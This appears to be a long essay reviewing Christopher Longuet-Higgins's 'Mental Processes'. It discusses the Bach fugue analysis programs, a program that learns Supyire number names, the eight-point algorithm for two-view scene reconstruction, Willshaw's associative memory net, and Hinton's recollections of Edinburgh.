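If we number the piano keys in an octave from 0 for C to 11 for B, a fifth is seven keys and a major third is four. A note *x* fifths and *y* major thirds above C is therefore on key 7*x* + 4*y*, after adding or subtracting twelves to bring the answer into the range from 0 to 11. C sharp is one fifth down and two thirds up, at (−1, 2), so its key is −7 + 8 = 1. D flat is one fifth down and one third down, at (−1, −1), which gives −7 − 4 = −11, and adding twelve gives 1. A pianist plays both notes with the same key, but they are in different places on the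 grid and belong to different harmonies.

With pure tuning, the two notes would also sound different. A pure fifth multiplies the frequency by 3/2 and a pure major third by 5/4. C sharp would then have 25/24 times the frequency of the C below it, and D flat 16/15 times, so D flat would be about 2.4 per cent higher in frequency than C sharp. Longuet-Higgins and Steedman wrote that the keyboard tricks the ear into supposing that three major thirds make an octave, and that their program had to expose this trickery.

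The program starts with all 24 major and minor keys and crosses off those that do not contain the notes it receives. The first note always rules out ten. Fugue 4 of Book I begins on piano keys 1, 0, 4 and 3. After three notes, only F minor and C sharp minor are left. The first note would be written as D flat in F minor and as C sharp in C sharp minor. The fourth note belongs only to C sharp minor, so the program chooses that key and writes the first note as C sharp. It also allows for minor scales, in which composers of Bach's time altered the sixth note on the way up and the seventh on the way down.

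Sometimes a note rules out every remaining key, or the subject ends with several still possible. The program then prefers a key whose keynote is the first note of the subject or, failing that, one in which the first note is a fifth above the keynote. This is a softened version of a textbook rule of fugue. The program used it at the end of 17 subjects and, according to the table of results, partway through another five, so nearly half its answers relied on a convention about how fugues begin. A listener who knew the style might use the convention too, but it would be less help with a folk song.

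Once the program has chosen the key, it places the notes outside that key on the grid. In the subject of Fugue 24 of Book I, in B minor, piano key 0 occurs first as C natural and later as B sharp. The program correctly tells them apart with a rule about runs of neighbouring piano keys. The first two notes of such a run must be related as B is to C, one step left and one step down on the grid, and so must the last two. The first time, piano key 0 falls to B, which belongs to B minor, so it must be C. Later it rises to C sharp, so it must be B sharp. When this rule does not apply, the program puts the note where the total number of grid steps to the notes already placed is smallest.

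The program found the right key for all 48 fugues and wrote every accidental as Bach did. It left a choice between two positions on the grid only once, and both gave the same written note. But Longuet-Higgins and Steedman knew of another Bach fugue, the second Kyrie of the Mass in B minor, where the program would choose the wrong key because the second note breaks the rule of congruence. They wrote that "such liberties are the very stuff of artistic creation," which is fair to Bach but also helps to excuse the theory's failure.

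### Whether listeners follow the same rules

Agreement with Bach's score shows that fairly simple rules can recover a melody's key and much of its metre from its notes, but not that listeners use those rules. Trained musicians would mostly write down what Bach wrote, so his notation is a reasonable stand-in for their final answer, but it doesn't record when they reached that answer or what mistakes they made on the way. In 1971 the two men also relied on their own ears to decide which of the program's mistakes a musician would make. The theory cannot be refuted if every failure can be explained as a trick of Bach's.

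They could have tested the harmonic program more severely, because it gives the note at which it settles on a key. In Fugue 20 of Book I it does so at the fifth of 31 notes, and in Fugue 10 of Book II only at the eighteenth of 46. An experimenter could stop the music at different points and ask listeners to sing the keynote. If listeners were sure of the keynote after six notes of the second melody, the program would be wrong about how people recognize the key, even though it finds the right one.

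Steedman (1977), in *The perception of musical rhythm and metre*, turned the claim about metre into a prediction. Steedman, by then in the psychology department at Warwick, had extended the program to use the repetition of melodic phrases. In Fugue 4 of Book II, all the notes are the same length, so the 1971 program found nothing. But notes 4 to 6 repeat the shape of notes 1 to 3 at a different pitch, which suggests groups of three. Notes 13 to 15 repeat the opening twelve notes after it began, which suggests that the threes are in groups of four, exactly matching Bach's bar. The repetition is not exact, because a step of one piano key becomes a step of two, though each is a single step of the scale. The program therefore needs the key before it can recognise the repetition, and Steedman used the earlier harmonic program to find it.

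The new rules took the analysis further in 21 of the 48 subjects, correctly in 16 of them. Steedman predicted that where the program found the metre, people would hear it too, even in a performance without stresses or changes of timing, and that where it went wrong, they would make the same mistakes. When the paper appeared, he was testing this on people using artificial performances, a comparison with human errors that the 1971 paper had lacked. But he already knew of one exception. In Fugue 3 of Book I, the program put the larger beats in the wrong place, which he called "not a mistake that a human listener could possibly make". He traced the fault to a descending pattern that the program should have treated as a kind of scale, and left it uncorrected because defining such patterns would be very elaborate.

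Steedman also compared his approach with that of Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI who had written a program called LISTENER in 1968. LISTENER also treated long notes as likely accents. It grew out of Simon's theory of how people continue a series of letters in which every letter follows a hidden rule. Steedman objected that melodies contain exceptions and can change key or metre partway through. A program that considered all the notes at once would classify such a piece as ambiguous, whereas a listener who takes them in order hears one key and then another. This is a good argument for the rule of congruence, which Steedman renamed the principle of consistency. However, Simon's theory predicted how hard people would find each letter series, and neither Bach program offered that kind of evidence.

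Real performers also help the listener by stressing some notes and stretching others, but the stretching makes the note lengths irregular. In 1976 Longuet-Higgins wrote a program that could transcribe a live performance of a melody and follow the player through changes of speed. The player first had to play a bar of beats on a low note. Steedman pointed out that this requirement left Longuet-Higgins's own question open, since people can find the beat without a count-in.

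### Learning the names of numbers

The Bach programs learned nothing; Longuet-Higgins and Steedman supplied every rule. They admitted that they had no idea how to write a program that could form its own description of a composer's style. One program in the language part of the book does form its own rules, but in a much smaller domain.

The papers in this part range from the sounds of speech to meaning, and Longuet-Higgins treats language as a set of procedures throughout. He had argued for this with Stephen Isard, his partner on the noughts and crosses program. In *Modal tic-tac-toe*, Isard and Longuet-Higgins (1973) held that truth alone cannot explain how people use English, because whether a remark is appropriate also depends on the states of the speaker and the hearer. Number names mostly avoid this difficulty, since each has a definite value and anyone can check the program's answer.

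*A Program which Learns to Count*, by Power and Longuet-Higgins, describes a program that learns number names from a teacher, who types each name with its value in figures. In the sample lesson, the teacher uses English words to teach the number system of Supyire, a language of Mali in which people count in twenties and eighties. At the start, the program can do arithmetic but has no number names. The teacher gives it the words for one to ten, and it stores each with its number. Then the teacher types "ten and one" with the value 11. The program looks up "ten" and "one", finds that their values add up to 11, and classifies "and" as a connecting word. It now has a rule for 10 + 1 and can name 11 when asked.

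The program cannot yet name 19, but when the teacher types "ten and nine" without a value, it returns a tentative 19 by analogy and prompts the teacher to confirm it. Once the teacher does, the program has 10 + 1 and 10 + 9 as examples of one pattern, and it generalizes the pattern to every number from one to nine. It then gives 15 for "ten and five" without asking for confirmation. If the teacher types "why?", it prints the structure it has found, in this case a ten and a five with "and" between them.

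The program also rejects incorrect lessons. When the teacher says that "twenty and one" is 22, it replies that this is unintelligible, because it can't find a way to get 22 from 20 and 1 by arithmetic. Later, when it can add numbers to twenty, it answers "surely not" to the claim that "twenty and ten" is 37.

The new word "score" introduces multiplication. The teacher types "score two" with the value 40. Since two divides 40 exactly, the program interprets "score" as twenty times the number that follows. After a few more examples, including "score three" for 60, it can combine multiplication with addition. When asked for the name of 76, it gives "score three and ten and six", which nobody has taught it. By the end of the lesson it has seven rules, covering both twenties and eighties, that let it name numbers up to 399.

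This is a clear and plausible theory of how people use number names. A few rules produce hundreds of names, and a person who knows the rules can understand a number name they have never heard. It is less plausible as a theory of how children learn the names. The program starts with numbers, addition and multiplication built in and has to learn only the words, whereas a child may be learning all of these together. The program also relies on a careful teacher, because it could take a very long time to learn the system from examples in a random order.

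Yet its guesses could be compared with children's. English-speaking children sometimes count "twenty-eight, twenty-nine, twenty-ten". The program would presumably make the same guess after learning the English names up to twenty-nine, since "twenty-ten" follows the pattern. In the Supyire lesson, "twenty and ten" is the correct name for 30, so a child learning that system should not make this mistake.

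## Vision, memory and the reviews of the book

The Bach programs and the number-learning program are attempts to state how people do something. The vision and memory papers in *Mental Processes* fit that description less easily. Longuet-Higgins's best-known contribution to vision is a piece of geometry used mostly by engineers. The memory papers describe a network of switches, a kind of model that he in 1973 ranked below abstract theories of the mind.

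### A scene from two views

All the vision papers in the book are about inferring the structure of a scene from two views of it, according to the publisher's description on AbeBooks. *A computer algorithm for reconstructing a scene from two projections* (Longuet-Higgins, 1981) gave a simple method for doing this when the relationship between the two viewpoints is unknown. A surveyor with two photographs may have this problem, and so may a person using both eyes, because the brain's other information about where each eye is pointing is much less accurate than the retinal images. A person moving with one eye shut also gets two views, one after the other.

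Marr and Tomaso Poggio had divided the task into two steps. The first is to match points in one image to points in the other, and the second is to work out distances from the differences in position. Longuet-Higgins assumed the matching was complete and dealt only with the second step.

A point in the scene and the two camera positions form a triangle, so the two lines of sight and the line joining the cameras all lie in one plane. This is called the epipolar constraint. To write it as an equation, let (x, y, 1) stand for a point in the first image, with x and y measured in units of the camera's focal length, and let (x′, y′, 1) stand for the matching point in the second. Then

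(x′, y′, 1) E (x, y, 1)ᵀ = 0

where the ᵀ turns the row of numbers into a column. E is a 3-by-3 matrix, a table of nine numbers that depend only on how the second camera is turned and shifted relative to the first. Multiplied out, with e₁₁ to e₃₃ as the nine numbers, the equation is

x′x e₁₁ + x′y e₁₂ + x′ e₁₃ + y′x e₂₁ + y′y e₂₂ + y′ e₂₃ + x e₃₁ + y e₃₂ + e₃₃ = 0

Each match gives one such equation, in which only the nine e's are unknown. If we double all nine, the equation still holds, so the matches can fix only the ratios between them. Eight of these ratios are independent, so eight matches are enough unless the points are in some special arrangement. Similarly, the images don't fix the size of the scene. A model village photographed by a camera that moves a centimetre can look just like a real village photographed by one that moves a metre. Longuet-Higgins therefore took the distance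 between the viewpoints as one unit.

Tomasi, in *The Eight-Point Algorithm*, a teaching note, explains how to get from the matrix to the scene:

1. Find the direction that the matrix turns into zero. The camera moved along this line, but it could have gone either way.
2. Find the rotations of the camera that fit the matrix. There are two, which makes four possible motions in all.
3. For each motion, calculate where the lines of sight to each point meet.
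4. Keep the motion that puts the points in front of both cameras. Only one does.

The simplest case is a camera that moves one unit to the right without turning. A point X units to the right, Y units up and Z units ahead appears at x = X/Z and y = Y/Z in the first image. In the second, x′ = (X − 1)/Z and y′ = Y/Z, so its height in the image has not changed. The matrix is

```
0   0   0
0   0  -1
0   1   0
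```

and the long equation shrinks to y − y′ = 0. Subtracting x′ from x gives 1/Z, so the depth Z is 1/(x − x′). If x is 0.5 and x′ is 0.25, the depth is 1/0.25, or 4 units, and the point is 2 units to the right.

### Noise and Hartley's remedy

Small errors matter most for distant points. If we measure x′ as 0.26 instead of 0.25, the calculated depth in the example is about 4.2 instead of 4. At a depth of 40, where x and x′ differ by only 0.025, the same error gives a depth of about 67.

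Errors also affect the matrix itself, and many researchers came to think the method too sensitive to be of much use. *In Defense of the Eight-Point Algorithm* (Hartley, 1997) attributed this sensitivity to the way they had set up the arithmetic. In a 200-by-200-pixel image, a typical point is (100, 100, 1), so the nine coefficients in its equation range from 1 to 10,000. With more than eight matches, the usual method for finding the best compromise multiplies these coefficients in pairs, giving numbers from 1 to 100 million. Very small changes in the measurements can then change the answer greatly.

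Hartley's remedy was to shift the points in each image so that their centre was at zero, and rescale them so that their average distance from it was √2. After finding the matrix, he reversed these changes. He tested this on five pairs of images, including pictures of houses, a statue and a corridor, with 100 random selections of points for each number of matches. The errors were often as large as 10 pixels without the remedy. With it, the method did almost as well as the best methods that improve an estimate step by step, and ran about 20 times faster.

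Coordinates in units of the focal length are already about the right size, so the method's bad reputation may come more from later users working in pixels than from the 1981 paper. But when the focal length is unknown, pixel coordinates are all a user has. *The Fundamental matrix* extended the theory to this case. Hartley notes, however, that two such views determine the scene only up to a projective distortion, which keeps straight lines straight but can change lengths and angles.

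The method is now a standard tool. Tomasi notes that engineers typically use its result as the starting point for a further calculation, which refines the estimates of the camera motion and the scene together. Since 2005 a leading computer vision conference has awarded a Longuet-Higgins Prize to papers from ten years earlier that have remained influential.

### What the method explains about human sight

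The algorithm proves that two views can contain enough information to recover both the scene and the relation between the viewpoints. A psychologist therefore need not assume that the brain knows exactly where the eyes are pointing. This contributes to the theory of vision by showing what the brain could work out from the images, but it does not explain how the brain does so. The algorithm also does not match points between the two views, which the brain has to do.

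Longuet-Higgins's later work gives a reason to doubt that people use the eight-point method. His 1987 conference paper *Double and Triple Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Two Views* explained that two views of five points usually allow two interpretations, while six or more points generally allow only one. The method therefore uses more points than the problem generally requires, because eight points make the equations easy to solve. If people could judge depth correctly from two views of six points and nothing else, they could not be using the eight-point method, though they might still be using the epipolar constraint.

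The eight-point algorithm fails when all the visible points lie on certain curved surfaces that pass through both viewpoints. Longuet-Higgins discussed this problem in "Configurations that Defeat the Eight-Point Algorithm", which Faugeras (2004), in *In Memory of Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*, cites as a chapter of *Mental Processes*. If all the points lie in a plane, there are generally two interpretations, whatever method one uses. Some curved surfaces allow three. In one example in the 1987 paper, the same two images of five points fit three different scenes, in which the first point is about 2.6, 52 and 63 units away.

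"The simplest scenes are often the most perceptually confusing!" Longuet-Higgins wrote. Yet a person looking at a wall with both eyes does not usually see it switch between two positions, presumably because they have other clues, such as perspective, shading and a rough sense of where their eyes are pointing. An experimenter could remove these clues and see whether the second interpretation appears. The 1987 paper reports no such experiment. Its conclusions are a warning to designers of computer vision systems not to assume that every set of visual data has a single best interpretation.

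The 1981 paper mentions both surveying and human vision, but its success has been more technological than scientific, to use the terms of Longuet-Higgins's comment on Lighthill.

### A memory made of switches

The memory papers are among his earliest work on the mind. According to the AbeBooks description, he asked readers to treat them "indulgently", as a physical scientist's first attempt to climb out of "the mindless world of atoms and molecules". He wrote them at Edinburgh with David Willshaw, his doctoral student, and Peter Buneman.

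In his thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, Willshaw (1971) wanted a memory that was both distributed and associative. In a distributed memory, one location can help to store many items, whereas in an ordinary computer memory each location helps to store only one. An associative memory stores items in pairs, so that one member of the pair, the cue, brings back the other. Willshaw also wanted the memory to work even if part of it were damaged or the cue were slightly wrong.

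Some scientists had compared the brain to a hologram, a photographic plate in which each part records information about the whole picture. The Edinburgh group began with the Holophone, a similar device for signals that unfold in time, such as sounds. Willshaw found that it was poor at recalling segments of random noise. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive as models of memory. The group's simplest device was the associative net.

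The net is a grid in which every input line crosses every output line, with a switch at each crossing. All the switches are off at first. To store a pair of patterns, we activate some input lines for the cue and some output lines for the pattern that goes with it, then turn on every switch where two active lines cross. A switch that is already on from an earlier pair stays on.

Suppose that the net has input lines 1 to 4 and output lines A to D. We first store the cue 1, 2 with the pattern A, B, and then the cue 2, 3 with the pattern B, C. The switches are now as follows, with 1 for on:

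| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs use the switch at 2B. To recall the first pattern, we activate lines 1 and 2 and count how many signals reach each output line through switches that are on. A and B each receive two, C receives one and D none. If an output line fires only when it receives as many signals as the cue has active lines, the threshold is two, and the net correctly returns A and B. Activating lines 2 and 3 likewise returns B and C.

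With a lower threshold, the net can sometimes recall a memory from part of a cue. If the threshold is one, line 1 alone brings back A and B, but line 2 alone brings back A, B and C, a mixture of both memories.

Storing too much also causes mistakes. Adding a third pair, the cue 1, 4 with the pattern C, D, turns on the switch at 1C. The cue 1, 2 now sends two signals to C as well, and the net wrongly returns A, B and C.

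We can estimate the capacity of a larger net in the same way, using 1,000 input lines, 1,000 output lines, and ten active lines on each side of every pair. After about 6,900 random pairs, half of the million switches are on. An output line that should stay silent fires by mistake only if all ten switches connecting it to the cue's active lines are on. The chance of this is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so a recalled pattern contains its ten correct lines and about one wrong one. After twice as many pairs, three quarters of the switches are on, the chance rises to (3/4)¹⁰, and there are about 56 wrong lines.

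A very large net can store the most when about half its switches are on. It can then hold up to 0.69 bits per switch (the natural logarithm of 2), where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An ordinary computer memory holds at most one bit per location. Willshaw found that the net could come fairly close to the theoretical optimum if its messages were highly redundant, as they are when only a few of many lines are active. It could also cope with a slightly wrong cue or with damage, but then it stored less.

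Kohonen (1972) groups the idea with earlier work by Karl Steinbuch as a non-holographic memory based on a matrix of switches.

In a later survey of the group's work between 1967 and 1972, Willshaw wrote that they had been particularly interested in memories that could be built from neural tissue. The switches could stand for synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. In his thesis, Willshaw found a strong relationship between the associative net and a recent theory of the cerebellum. Although Longuet-Higgins preferred programs to models of the brain, he had helped to invent one of the simplest and clearest models of how a piece of brain might store memories.

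This is not a plain contradiction, because the rule for setting the switches is an algorithm that anyone can run on a computer to see where it fails. It also gives an example of how ideas about the hardware can suggest an algorithm, which Longuet-Higgins's reply to Waddington did not. The assumption that many simple connections share the work leads to a particular method of recall and to particular mistakes. An overloaded net adds wrong details to what it recalls, and a psychologist could check whether people do the same under similar conditions. But the net doesn't explain how we choose a cue or what we do with a memory once we have it, so Longuet-Higgins could reasonably think that a theory of thought needed more.

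### Hinton's account of the disagreement

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, came to Edinburgh in 1972 as Longuet-Higgins's doctoral student. Neural networks are systems of simple connected units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh, Hinton recalled that Longuet-Higgins gave up on neural networks at about the time Hinton arrived. Winograd's program had helped convince Longuet-Higgins that symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, was the right approach. The change was probably more gradual, since he had published the Bach programs in 1971 while the memory work continued.

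Hinton planned to build a system that would learn language without an innate grammar, and Longuet-Higgins kept trying to persuade him that this was nonsense. Most of their meetings were shouting matches or close to it. Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic AI if his networks were not working in six months, and then ask for another six. He gave a shorter account in the *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, where he also described Longuet-Higgins's earlier work on networks as very nice.

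Hinton attributed the disagreement partly to taste. Longuet-Higgins "liked clean, neat things" and disliked probabilities. In keeping with this, the memory group reasoned that two features, each of which can be present or absent, have structure only if at least one of their four possible combinations never occurs. Hinton would look for a correlation instead, which can exist even when all four occur. But he said the group's idea started him thinking about hidden units, the units between a network's input and its output.

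Other students told Hinton that networks could never be intelligent because they could not do recursion, in which a procedure interrupts itself to run a smaller version of the same task and then resumes. He answered them in his first talk to the research group, in 1973, using an associative memory. His network drew a capital I by drawing a T and then adding a stroke at the bottom. It had to use the same neurons for the T as for the I, so a short-term memory stored what they had been doing and restored it once the T was finished. Hinton did not think anyone understood the talk. His listeners wondered why he did not simply do recursion on a computer.

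Hinton's argument with Longuet-Higgins, his supervisor, was partly personal. Around 1975, at Sussex, Longuet-Higgins asked Hinton for help with a program for analysing music, and Hinton suggested a function that returned two results. By Hinton's account, Longuet-Higgins replied, "How come you can do this and you can't do anything else?" and apologised at once. By then Stephen Isard had in effect taken over as Hinton's adviser, and had suggested that he try networks on a simpler problem, recognising handwritten characters. Hinton thought Longuet-Higgins really wanted Richard Power, the co-author of the counting program, as his student. Still, Hinton adopted one piece of his supervisor's advice, "reading rots the mind", which meant trying to solve a problem before looking up what others had done.

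These are Hinton's memories after fifty years, and events have favoured him. He says that networks did not work very well for a long time, so Longuet-Higgins's doubts were reasonable in 1972. Hinton also argues that the Lighthill Report exempted Longuet-Higgins from its general condemnation by accepting AI that studied the brain. He mentions that Lighthill and Longuet-Higgins had been at school together at Winchester. But Longuet-Higgins objected to this emphasis on the brain in 1973, and Hinton's account of his change of mind helps to explain why.

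Hinton thinks Willshaw never got the credit he deserved. If John Hopfield's better-known memory network had come first, instead of about ten years later, people could easily have seen Willshaw's as an advance on it. Scientists still use the 1969 paper, and a 2023 *Nature Communications* study of memory in food-caching birds cites it, so the chapters for which Longuet-Higgins asked indulgence have lasted well.

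### Reviews and later assessments

Reviewing the book in *The Scientist*, Matheus considered Longuet-Higgins "undoubtedly qualified" to open the series and called the papers "diverse and original for their time", but regretted that he had not written a new book based on his unique perspective and experience. The complaint is fair, because a new book could have explained whether a method for reconstructing scenes counts as a theory of how people see, and what place a network of switches has in a science whose preferred theories are abstract programs. A collection, however, lets readers see the programs as he first presented them, including their faults, and this suits Longuet-Higgins because he wanted theories to be easy to demolish.

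Jeffrey Sokolov of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed *Mental Processes* in *Applied Psycholinguistics* in 1989. He cited Joan Bresnan on the mental representation of grammar, Richard Montague's *Formal Philosophy* and Carl Pollard's dissertation on formal grammars, so he seems to have been interested mainly in how the book's language papers compared with current linguistic theory. *Psychological Medicine* included the book in its short reviews in 1988, together with *Matters of Intelligence*, a collection edited by L. M. Vaina.

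Two tributes from 2004 cover different sides of Longuet-Higgins's work, one psychology and the other engineering. Hünefeldt and Brunetti's editorial, *Artificial intelligence as "theoretical psychology"*, discusses his contribution to cognitive science. Faugeras's tribute in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* cites four of his works, all about vision.
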